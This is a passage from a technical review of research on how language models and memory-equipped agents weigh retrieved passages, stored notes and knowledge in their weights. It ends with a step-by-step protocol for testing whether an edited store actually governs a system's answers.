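and the copied one otherwise. Here $C_2$ sets how much attention the head pays to the subject, and $C_4$ how strongly it turns the subject into the stored answer. $C_1$ and $C_3$ do the same for the token to be copied. The first head's job is to mark which token to copy. If a researcher removes it, the second head can no longer copy and only recalls facts. Removing the second head as well, because it looked like a "context head" earlier, would then destroy the recall that the researcher wanted to strengthen.

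Their method, JuICE, avoids this by running the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few selected heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. When given false paragraphs, Gemma gave the correct remembered answer only 0.2% of the time on average across the six kinds of facts. With JuICE it did so 73.4% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a version that ran the model once.

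The paragraphs supported wrong answers, so the right answers must have come from the weights. A model can therefore follow a passage almost every time and still store the old fact. Similarly, disabling edited table entries in LongCat-Flash-Lite brought back old answers. JuICE can also make a model rely more on its prompt. It raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% on five sets of questions where the model was supposed to follow its prompt.

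### Small changes to the prompt

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. It confirmed that larger models tend to rely more on memory, but also found that details that should hardly matter could reverse the result.

When the prompt contained a false statement and ended with the original question, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When the prompt kept the false statement but ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the remembered capital for 95.0% of the test set.

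Unrelated text also had large effects. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, it lowered that share by up to 38.8 percentage points.

The researchers gave every model raw text, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the exact figures may not carry over to everyday use. They used the "logit lens", which converts the state after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Because the researchers did not intervene on any attention heads, this shows roughly where the preference becomes readable, but not what produces it.

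These results suggest that several pathways add support for each answer, that the wording of the prompt changes how strong those pathways are, and that the model gives the answer with more total support. They make a fixed switch between memory and context unlikely. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tentatively reaches a similar view of conflicts between two facts both stored in the weights. It suggests that no universal circuit handles these conflicts and that the pathway the prompt activates most strongly determines the answer.

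### How Atlas copies from a passage

The causal tracing behind ROME is one form of activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. For the museum example, an experimenter could run the model with a passage naming Peter Lund and save its state at one token and layer. They would then run the model with the original passage, which names Ruth Havel, and insert the saved state. If the answer moves towards "Peter Lund", that state can carry the name from the passage to the output.

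Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, did this with Atlas, the retrieval system that followed its index closely when researchers swapped one Wikipedia copy for another. They measured

$$Y = \log\frac{P(\text{altered answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}$$

and how much each inserted state raised it. They used only questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage, so the weights could always have supplied the true answer.

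Atlas mostly followed the altered passage. Almost all the effect came from patching the states at the answer's tokens in that passage. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network contributed more than attention did.

In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson tested how Atlas determines that a passage is relevant. They kept the altered answer, added noise to the vectors for the passage's subject or for the words stating the relation, and then restored the clean states piece by piece. The subject and relation mattered about equally, mainly in the early layers, while the answer tokens mattered in later layers. They conclude that Atlas first checks whether the passage fits the question and then copies the answer.

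That judgement can be crude. When asked for the capital of Sweden, Atlas answered "Milan" if the passage said that Milan had become Sweden's capital in 1634, and "Stockholm" if the passage said that Milan had become Italy's capital instead. But it also answered "Milan", with a probability of 0.98, when the passage said only that Milan had become well known in Sweden.

The main experiments used one-sentence passages built from templates. Real retrieved documents gave similar results, though the researchers kept only those with a single subject and a single possible answer. Atlas was also trained together with its retriever, and Farahani and Johansson say it is unclear whether an ordinary chat model given documents works the same way.

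### Suppressing feed-forward layers

If feed-forward layers hold most of a network's facts, suppressing them might make a model rely more on its documents. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Llama 3 8B. Suppressing these layers might also interfere with copying, because in Atlas, feed-forward layers helped to carry the copied answer.

Huang and colleagues first asked the model each question several times without a passage and took its most common answer as its belief. Two other language models then judged whether that belief contradicted an accurate passage. For each layer, the researchers measured the share of feed-forward neurons that were active:

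$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}[a_j > 0]$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons and $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$. They averaged this over the tokens of the answer. In layers 20 to 29, more neurons were active for answers that contradicted the passage than for answers that agreed with it.

Suppressing the layers the researchers had identified made the contradicting answers less likely, which they take as evidence that the layers help cause those answers. But because the passages were accurate, the contradicting answers were also mistakes, while the others were mostly right. The extra activity could therefore be connected with being wrong or unsure, as well as with drawing on memory.

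ParamMute first sets the feed-forward activations to zero in the eight layers with the largest difference, then trains the model to answer from passages and to prefer them to its own knowledge. The researchers tested it on CoFaithfulQA, whose questions have accurate passages that contradict the model's belief, and on ConFiQA, where the passages are deliberately false. The table gives averages over the parts of each benchmark, in percent.

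| Method | CoFaithfulQA: passage's answer | CoFaithfulQA: remembered answer | ConFiQA: passage's answer | ConFiQA: remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| Fine-tuning that includes altered passages | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |

ParamMute gave the passage's answer 6.17 points more often than ordinary RAG on CoFaithfulQA and 54.63 points more often on ConFiQA. Most of that improvement probably came from the training, since fine-tuning without suppression did almost as well or better. Removing only the suppression step barely changed ParamMute's score for following passages on CoFaithfulQA (from 69.54 to 69.47) and raised the rate of remembered answers from 6.18% to 7.01%. That rate was 7.20% when randomly chosen layers were suppressed instead, so the choice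 of layers mattered, but only by about one point.

Without a passage, suppression raised the model's perplexity on the correct answer from 28.44 to 261.89, as one would expect if the layers store facts. It also raised perplexity from 7.35 to 46.89 with a passage, so the layers must have helped the model use the passage too. The later training repaired this, lowering perplexity with a passage to 1.62.

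### How fine-tuning shifts the balance

Training can change how much a model relies on its weights, even when nobody intends it to. After learning to predict text, most models go through instruction tuning, which trains them on examples of requests and good responses. Many of the requests include a document, so one might expect instruction tuning to teach the model to use the documents it is given.

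Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, repeatedly tested three models of about 7 billion parameters during this training, using passages that contradicted the knowledge stored in their weights. Llama 2 7B answered from the passage about 30% of the time at first, then 60%, and later only around 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began. The same rise and fall appeared with all three models and all three sets of training data.

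They ruled out some simple explanations by changing the training data. One test asked about national capitals, so they removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital, but the decline remained. It also remained when they kept only examples that came with a document.

During training, a model can first learn to rely on supplied documents and then shift back toward its weights. Removing the quarter of the examples whose answers the model could predict best without the document nearly stopped this shift. If a request asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and includes an overview of his career, the model can ignore the overview and still answer correctly. Early in training, examples that need their documents have the highest loss, so they dominate the updates and the model learns to use the documents. After that, the redundant examples account for more of the remaining loss,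 and the model can reduce it by drawing on its weights. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer network, but they don't claim to have shown the exact process in full-sized models.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding altered passages to one training set helped the model follow false biographies, but did not help it follow an instruction to end a famous saying with the wrong word. It also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, from 76% to 62%. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) points to another part of the problem. Examples that depend on supplied text were rare in all three instruction sets the paper examined.

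In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tuned one copy of a model on requests with relevant passages and another on requests without them. On a set of questions with contradictory passages, the copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained with passages scored 72.3%, and the copy trained without them scored 60.7%. When no passage was available, models trained with passages did worse.

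Lee and colleagues also trained models on false facts. The models trained without passages memorised the false facts more thoroughly and forgot more of the true ones than those trained with passages. This fits the idea behind LMLMs, whose training also puts the answer in the input.

Lee and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't conflict with the rise and fall that Goyal and colleagues saw during training. Neither result supports a general rule about chat models, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

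### Predicting the source and changing it

Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal states, before the model has written a word, whether its answer will match the passage or its memory. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information related to the outcome, but the model might not use that information. For instance, models tend to give remembered answers about famous subjects, so a probe could do well just by detecting fame.

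*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models as having internal signals of a conflict that they fail to use effectively. The paper's conflict detector scored 84.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms. The detector uses text encoders separate from the model that answers, so a network can detect a conflict without helping to settle it.

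Methods for tracing an answer to its origin in the weights can also disagree. Augenstein describes a comparison in which one method looked for the most influential training examples and another for the most influential neurons. The two methods gave different explanations of which stored knowledge was responsible for a prediction.

Intervening gives better evidence, because the experimenter changes the network's state and sees what happens to the answer. According to *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that shifting the state along a single direction, a "knob", moves answers towards the context or towards memory. The 2026 paper notes that this and similar results don't show whether an unedited model uses those representations to choose. A strong enough intervention could override the network's normal behaviour, as multiplying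 a head by −0.7 may have done.

Patching with states from the model's own runs reduces this risk because the network really produces each inserted state. The result still applies only to the conditions of the test. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how models read computer code, repeats earlier researchers' warning that patching shows a causal contribution in a specified setup but does not fully explain the model's algorithm. If patching the state at "Lund" changes the answer from "Ruth Havel" to "Peter Lund", the experimenter has found a pathway that can carry the passage's answer in that model with that prompt. The experimenter would need a new test for a question that begins "Of course".

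## Agents that keep notes on past tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task one action at a time, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Its weights stay fixed between tasks, so it can't learn from one task to the next unless the software around it saves something. Many systems therefore keep notes in an external store. When a new task arrives, the software searches for notes on similar tasks and adds the closest matches to the prompt. This works like RAG, except that the text comes from the agent's own earlier work.

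In most of the earlier experiments, researchers changed a fact in the store and checked whether the changed fact appeared in the answer. That often isn't possible with these agents, because notes on how to do one task rarely contain the answer to the next. Researchers usually damage the notes instead and measure whether the agent completes fewer tasks.

### Full records and short lessons

Suppose an agent has to email the director of the Varnby Clock Museum. A full record lists every step: the agent opened the museum's website, tried the contact page, found the director, Ruth Havel, on the staff page and wrote to her. A short lesson might be "Look for a staff page before using a general contact form." The lesson takes up less of the prompt and applies to more tasks, but it leaves out most of what happened, and a capable model might have looked for a staff page anyway.

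Agents seem to benefit from saving either full records of past tasks or short lessons drawn from them. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* reports that saving full records of successful runs raised the success rate on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, from 73% to 89%. The system in *ReasoningBank* (2026) stores only short lessons from tasks the agent judged to be successes or failures. According to Google Research's announcement of *ReasoningBank*, these lessons raised success by 8.3% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, compared with an agent without memory. The researchers also report that the lessons worked better than competing methods that store full records. These comparisons measure overall success, so they can't show whether an agent uses what its notes contain.

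### Damaging the notes in different ways

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether four agent systems were faithful to their notes. They call an agent faithful if changing its notes changes its behaviour, which is close to what it means for a store to govern an answer.

| System | What it stores | When it adds notes |
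|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Full records of successful tasks, and lessons | Before the test only |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Earlier questions with the agent's outputs, and a sheet of reusable tips and code | During the test |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons only | During the test |
| G-Memory | Full records and lessons, shared by a team of agents | During the test |

The nine test environments were ALFWorld, WebArena, an online shop, two sets of mathematics problems and four sets of questions that mostly require knowledge. The paper's set-up section gives a total of ten models but lists thirteen, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each system ran with only some of the models and environments.

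The researchers either removed a type of note entirely, including its heading in the prompt, or kept the heading and changed what followed.

| Change | Full records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Text deleted, heading kept | Text deleted, heading kept |
| Shuffled | Steps put in random order | Not used |
| Corrupted | Not used | Some words dropped or replaced with error markers |
| Irrelevant | Records of unrelated tasks | General remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
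| Filler | Not used | Meaningless symbols |

These changes differ in how much of the original advice they remove. In the paper's example of a corrupted lesson, most of the advice is still readable, including the instruction to look up a person's exact name to avoid confusing people with similar names. An agent that behaves the same after this change may have understood the damaged lesson. Irrelevant text and filler are better tests because they leave none of the original advice.

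### Damaged records and damaged lessons

In ALFWorld tests of G-Memory running on Qwen3-235B-A22B, damaging the full records had a much larger effect than damaging the lessons.

| Notes the agents received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All intact | 78.4% |
| Records the agents had collected themselves, emptied | 71.6% |
| Records prepared in advance, replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |

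Of ALFWorld's 134 tasks, the agents completed about one fewer when symbols replaced every lesson, and about 41 fewer when irrelevant records replaced the original ones. The second drop may overstate how much the original records helped, because a record of the wrong task can also mislead an agent. The researchers avoided this problem with a different set of records by emptying them, and performance still dropped clearly, though by less, so the agents were evidently using what the records contained.

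Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet running on GPT-4o. Removing or emptying the full records lowered performance on most tasks, but changing the lessons usually made little difference. The main exceptions were two sets of difficult science and engineering questions, where changes to the records and the lessons affected the agent about equally.

An agent that has full records of past runs may not need lessons drawn from similar ones. ReasoningBank avoids this complication because it keeps no full records. Removing its lessons caused Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete fewer tasks on all four WebArena sites tested. Replacing the lessons with corrupted text, irrelevant remarks or symbols hardly lowered the model's success rate, and in some cases raised it slightly.

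The notes helped, but most of the benefit remained without their content. Testing the agent only with and without notes would have made it look as if the agent was learning from its lessons. The researchers suggest that the agent may benefit from superficial features, such as having a block of text in that place, but they didn't identify which feature matters.

The four sites had between 106 and 187 tasks each, so chance alone could move a success rate by several points and hide a small benefit from the content. However, the researchers found much the same pattern with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

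### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, which are often vague or don't fit the task. They examined tasks that ReasoningBank's agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three groups. In the first, the lessons distracted the agent from the user's request. In the second, the agent relied on wrong assumptions about a page. In the third, it drew a conclusion too early because of what had happened in earlier tasks. Distraction accounted for 61 to 87% of these failures in the two Qwen3 models, depending on the site. In Gemini 2.5 Flash it accounted for 19 to 45%, and early conclusions were the largest group on two of the four sites.

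In one case, a user asked how much money to expect back for a cancelled order, including shipping. One lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, didn't open the details, and reported $2,126.32, which the grader marked wrong. Without lessons, the agent opened the details of a different order and correctly reported $365.42.

These failures complicate the claim that agents ignore their lessons, because here the agent seems to have followed one. The main experiments measured only how many tasks an agent completed, so the effects of good and bad lessons could have cancelled out in the total, and replacing the lessons with symbols would have removed both effects. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the agent's actions on each task, with repeated runs to show how much those actions vary by chance.

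The second proposed cause is a bias inside the model that favours recent text over retrieved notes. The researchers divided ExpeL's prompt into the system's instructions, the lessons, the full records and the agent's steps so far on the current task, and estimated how much each part influenced the output. Their measure starts from the attention weights $A_{h,l}$ of head $h$ in layer $l$ and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the model's output:

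$$\text{IG}_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^\top \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

The derivative measures how much the loss would change if an attention weight changed slightly, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices element by element. A part of the prompt scores high if the model attends to it and the output is sensitive to that attention. To save memory, the researchers approximated this score with the gradients of the token vectors.

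In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the lessons scored low throughout the network, the full records scored moderately, and the current steps dominated the later layers. These results agree with the other experiments but don't show that a bias is responsible, since useless text should also score low. The researchers also took the measurement just before the agent's final action, so they could have missed the effect of a lesson about how to begin a task. That effect could have occurred many steps earlier and would by then be part of the current steps.

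Their third explanation is that some tasks don't require notes, because the model already knows enough. To test this, they ran ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, using 100 questions from each set. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Notes | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| All intact | 62 | 48 |
| Full records emptied | 65 | 43 |
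| Full records irrelevant | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 |

Even damaging the full records made little difference here, so the agent evidently didn't depend on either kind of note. It is less clear where it got its answers instead. Some of the facts may have come from searches rather than from the weights, since in the paper's example of a question about a Russian grand duke's wife, ExpeL's notes come from an agent that searches Wikipedia.

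Poorly written lessons are unlikely to fully explain why models are insensitive to changes in their lessons. In ExpeL, the model writes its own lessons, so a larger model should write better ones. Across six Qwen3 models, the larger ones completed more tasks but were just as insensitive to these changes.

### Facts that only the notes contain

Lessons about method are hard to study because a model can often work out the same method by itself. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, avoided this problem by testing agents on facts they could get only from earlier sessions. In one task, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund, and the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount. Other tasks involved personal appointments and computer system settings.

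A program checked that the needed values did not appear in the later request or in the database. In early runs, some agents issued the refund in the first session, so the later task looked complete before it began. The researchers therefore counted a success only if the agent produced the correct result during the later session. Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier facts, so neither knowledge in its weights nor lucky guesses could explain later successes.

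The hardest tasks used facts that had changed, such as a refund that the customer and agent had renegotiated. With a memory that searched earlier sessions by similarity of meaning, the latest value was among the retrieved notes in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30. Mishra and Mishra call the share of such cases in which the agent doesn't act on the correct value the ignore rate:

$$\text{ignore rate} = 1 - \frac{30}{55} \approx 0.45$$

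With only 55 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and 60%. The measured rate may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers' program searched the agent's commands only for the exact value. A person checked 100 sessions and agreed with the program on 93. In the other seven, the program missed that the agent had used the value, usually because the agent had changed its format.

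The model's weights couldn't contain the refund, so they didn't override the notes in these failures. The old and new amounts often appeared side by side in the retrieved notes, with nothing to show which was newer. The agent sometimes chose the old amount, averaged the two or asked the user. When it chose the old amount, its answer came from the notes, just as other models' wrong answers came from outdated Wikipedia passages.

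Other forms of memory worked much better than search with the same facts. One rewrote a summary after each session, and another kept a list of facts and overwrote the old value when a new one arrived. The tests covered GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three kinds of task. Depending on the model and kind of task, the success rate on memory-dependent tasks was 30 to 95% with search, 80 to 100% with summaries and 70 to 100% with the list. All three models succeeded every time when they received complete transcripts in order, so they were able to identify the latest value when the notes showed the sequence of events.

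In up to half of the sessions on tasks that needed several facts at once, GPT-4.1 mini also failed to use everything it had been given, even with complete transcripts. It tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the request and leave out the rest.

### Harm from outdated notes

Mishra and Mishra also deliberately added outdated records to the memory, at rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and compared success with and without them. They ran this test only on customer support, with 50 sessions per condition, apparently 20 of which depended on memory.

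At the higher rate, outdated records lowered success by 25 percentage points for a memory that combined search with a list of facts. This was the only statistically significant harm ($p = 0.030$ after correction for multiple comparisons). With the list of facts alone, success fell by 20 points, but the drop was not significant after correction (uncorrected $p = 0.013$). Contradictory and distracting records had small, non-significant effects.

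With about 20 relevant sessions per condition, a 25-point loss is only five tasks, so the size of the harm is very uncertain. The null results are also weak evidence, since a test this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the memory kept running throughout, so the significant result suggests that its contents caused the harm. Adding a second memory system isn't enough to make an agent safer. On changed facts, the combined memory did worse than the list alone in all three kinds of task, because the search retrieved old values that the list had overwritten.

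### Choosing notes by testing them

If an irrelevant or outdated note can do harm, one solution is to test each note before using it. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describes a method that does this. A broad search first proposes some notes. For each candidate, the model answers the question without any notes, then with that note, and then with an altered version of it. If $s$ is the score of an answer, then

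$$\text{utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

The method keeps a note if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. The stability condition excludes notes that work better after alteration. Srivastava describes it as a check that a note's benefit survives small changes, but the formula doesn't quite do that, since a note that loses all its benefit when altered gets a high stability score and passes.

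The test set had 87 questions about long conversations, with 89 useful notes, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 harmful ones written to mislead.

| Method | Average score | Questions passed | Harmful notes selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each note | 0.846 | 81.6% | 0% |
| Search by meaning | 0.839 | 78.2% | 60.9% |
| Full conversation history | 0.515 | 21.8% | Not comparable |
| No notes | 0.429 | 3.4% | 0% |

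The method passed only three more of the 87 questions than ordinary search did. Its perfect record on harmful notes is less impressive than it looks, because it could use test-set labels that identified the harmful notes. It also scored each trial answer against the correct answer, which an agent doing real work wouldn't have. Srivastava acknowledges the dependence on labels and says a deployed version would have to predict a note's role instead.

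The comparison is still useful for studying past tasks whose answers are known. On average, a useful note raised the score by 0.307, an irrelevant one lowered it by 0.009 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.033. The small effect of harmful notes helps explain how ordinary search could select so many of them and still score almost as well.

Altering a useful note reduced the score by only 0.027 on average, so the altered notes kept most of the benefit. The meaning of this result depends on how much of the original fact stayed readable. Testing notes one at a time can also miss a note that helps only together with another.

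### When ignoring a note makes sense

An agent may be right to ignore a note that is vague or repeats what it already knows, although Zhao and colleagues treat insensitivity to lessons as a failure. One of ExpeL's lessons advises refining a search if it keeps returning unrelated results. Most current models would do that without the lesson, so replacing it with symbols should change nothing. The failures in ReasoningBank are stronger evidence for this view, because the agent did better without the lessons in those cases. Zhao and colleagues partly accept the point, and recommend that agents retrieve notes only when a task needs them.

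This reply explains the results for ExpeL and G-Memory fairly well, because their lessons came with full records that may have made them redundant. It doesn't fully explain the results for ReasoningBank. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four sites, which suggests they had some value, but replacing them with symbols preserved the benefit, which suggests it didn't come from their advice. The agent may have been reasonable to ignore the advice, but if it did, its gain over an agent without memory is poor evidence that it learned from its past.

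The reply also fails for most of the refund cases, because the agent needed a specific amount to complete the task and had no other source for it. An agent that has the latest amount but refunds the old one has made a mistake, whatever the reason.

In a smaller test of 50 sessions for each type of memory, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the tasks that depended on changed facts, even with complete transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of them with the same transcripts. In some of the failures, Opus 4.8 quoted the right amount but declined to issue the refund without a supervisor's approval, because the only record of the new amount was its own earlier confirmation of what the customer had said. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct for a real business, since a dishonest customer could raise a refund in the same way. These refusals would be counted as memory failures in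 a test that measures only completed tasks.

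## How to test whether the store decides the answer

Suppose an assistant names the right director for every one of a thousand museums in its index. Let $\theta$ be the probability that it takes an answer from the index, so that it takes the answer from its weights with probability $1-\theta$. If the index gives the name $s$ and the weights give $w$, the probability that the assistant outputs the name $a$ is

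$$P(a) = \theta\,\mathbb{I}[s = a] + (1-\theta)\,\mathbb{I}[w = a]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

If the index and the weights both hold "Ruth Havel", the probability of "Ruth Havel" is $\theta + (1-\theta) = 1$ for every value of $\theta$, so a tester can't use these answers to estimate $\theta$. But if the index holds "Peter Lund" while the weights still hold "Ruth Havel", the probability of "Peter Lund" is $\theta$, and the tester can estimate it from the fraction of answers that are "Peter Lund".

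Real systems also misread passages and misremember facts. If testers knew how often each source led to an error, they could learn something about $\theta$ from the errors in an unaltered run. But measuring those rates requires testing the two sources separately, which again means altering the system.

An estimate from cases where the index and the weights conflict applies only to such cases. A model could rely on its index in ordinary use but on its weights when an entry contradicts them. This limitation matters little for most practical purposes, because correcting an outdated entry creates such a conflict.

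### Three rates and their baselines

For each of $n$ facts, let $o_i$ be the original answer, $c_i$ the new value that the tester puts in the store, and $Y_i$ the system's answer in a given state. Three rates describe the results:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{I}[Y_i(\text{changed}) = c_i], \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{I}[Y_i(\text{changed}) = o_i]$$

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{I}[Y_i(\text{deleted, lookups off}) = o_i]$$

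$F$ is the following rate, $V$ is the reversion rate, and $L$ is the leakage after deletion. $F$ and $V$ usually add up to less than 1 because the system can give a third answer, so it is better to report them separately than to combine them in the memorization ratio, $V/(F+V)$.

Some matches happen by chance. If the tester changes a scientist's nationality to "American", a model that knows nothing about the scientist may well say "American" anyway. The tester therefore also runs the system with no entry for the fact, measures how often it gives the new value, and subtracts this baseline $B$ from $F$. Similarly, the tester subtracts the guessing rate $G$ from the leakage $L$. A good estimate of $G$ is how often the model correctly answers the same kind of question about invented subjects, with lookups off.

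### Persuasion and susceptibility

Counting answers misses smaller effects. A passage might raise the probability of "Peter Lund" from 1% to 40% while "Ruth Havel" stays ahead at 50%. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, two scores from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* can measure such shifts. The persuasion score of a passage $c$ for a question $q$ compares the probabilities of all possible answers with and without the passage:

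$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

This quantity, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the passage changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. The susceptibility of a question is its average over many passages:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q)$$

Persuasion is therefore a property of a single passage, and susceptibility is how easily passages in general change the model's answer to one question. On 73 of 122 kinds of open question, Pythia-6.9b was significantly less susceptible when the subject was real than when it was invented, possibly because its weights already held information about the real subjects.

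The persuasion score doesn't show which answer the model moved toward. Suppose that without a passage the model gives Ruth Havel a probability of 0.90, and Peter Lund and Ines Falk 0.01 each. A passage naming Lund raises Lund to 0.80 and lowers Havel to 0.10. If the model had misread the passage and raised Falk to 0.80 instead, the persuasion score would still be 3.3.

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fixed this with a score aimed at a chosen answer. Its simplest version is

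$$\text{BasicTPS} = p(c^* \mid c, q) - p(c^* \mid q)$$

where $c^*$ is the answer the passage supports. In the example it is 0.79 when the model moves to Lund and 0 when it moves to Falk. If every changed entry reaches the model and the tester samples answers at their natural probabilities, the average of this score over all the facts is what $F - B$ estimates.

Both papers approximated the probability of an answer by the probability of its first token. This works badly for names such as "Peter Lund" and "Peter Holm", which share a first token. Counting complete answers is cruder but avoids this problem.

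### Finding out what the model already knows

The tester should first turn lookups off, ask every question in several wordings, and record the model's answers. Without this record, the tester could conclude that the store overrode the model's weights when the weights contained no answer.

A model that knows a fact may still take its answer from the retrieved passages, so knowing the fact doesn't show that the answer came from its weights. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this with answers that contained a date or number from the passages. It replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the model again. If the model repeated the original value, the answer was counted as coming from its weights. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the value without any passages in 220 cases. It kept its original answer in 13.2% of these and followed the altered passages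 in the other 191. Among 205 cases where it couldn't produce the value unaided, it kept the original answer in 2.9%, perhaps because the passages helped it recall the value.

The tester then chooses three kinds of fact. Known facts are those the model reliably gives without help, and they are the main place to look for overrides. Unknown facts are about real subjects, but the model doesn't give them without help. Invented facts are about subjects that don't exist, and they are used to measure the guessing rate. If a test used only unknown or invented facts, almost any model would appear to rely on its store, because its weights would hold no competing answer.

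### Changing the entries and tracing them

Next, the tester changes each entry and asks again. The size of the change strongly affects the answer. The table shows the percentage of the time that two models kept the original date when Abbas and colleagues moved it by different amounts.

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
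| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

A model that refuses to date the first iPhone to the 1800s is reasonably rejecting an implausible value, and its refusal is not evidence that it ignores its store in general. Testers can avoid misreading such refusals by trying several plausible values for each fact. This also shows whether one replacement was unusually easy to guess.

The change has to cover every place where the old answer appears. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have the year 2029 in its text. A model that took "2016" from the title seemed to answer from memory. After they corrected the titles and dropped questions that contained the answer, the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B seemed to answer from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. An index of web pages has more places to check, including link text,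 captions and dates.

For each answer, the tester saves a record of the retrieved pages. Without it, the tester could mistake a retrieval failure, or an old answer copied from another page, for a case where the knowledge in the model's weights overrode the retrieved text.

Testers should report answers that mention both values as a separate category, because it isn't obvious whether to count them as following the passages or leave them out. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5 14B gave both the altered value and the one from its weights, and added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as following the passages. Leaving them out would have raised the share of answers based on the weights from 13.3% to 20.0%.

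### Deleting the fact and disabling lookups

The tester now deletes every entry that states the fact, including those that use another name for the subject or different wording. Otherwise a leftover entry can restore the answer, as the entry about the seat of government did in Raeesi and Roed's audit, and the tester might wrongly attribute the answer to the weights.

As in that audit, the tester asks the questions once with lookups on and once with them off, to separate answers the store still supplies from answers the weights can produce. Subtracting $G$ removes lucky guesses from the leakage figure.

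Deleting a passage can't replace changing it, because deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, and the model may find the same answer elsewhere. Abbas and colleagues tested how well the effect of removing each passage could identify answers that came from the model's weights. For six models, the chance of correctly telling a randomly chosen answer from the weights apart from one taken from the passages was between 0.54 and 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. A small effect from deletion therefore doesn't show that the passage went unused.

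### Random changes and harder questions

Any change to a prompt can alter an answer, so a tester could wrongly attribute a changed answer to the content of the edited entry. To measure the effect of editing alone, the tester changes an entry about another fact, matched for length and type, and leaves the target entry alone. Cai and colleagues used the same kind of control when they disabled randomly chosen table updates. Zhao and colleagues replaced agents' lessons with meaningless symbols for a similar purpose.

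Finally, the tester rewords the questions and adds some that depend on the changed fact, to check that the system can use the fact and isn't just repeating a phrase. If Peter Lund is now the director and was born in Oslo, the system should answer "Oslo" when asked where the museum's director was born. As in the editing studies, such a question is fair only if the system can answer "Where was Peter Lund born?" by itself.

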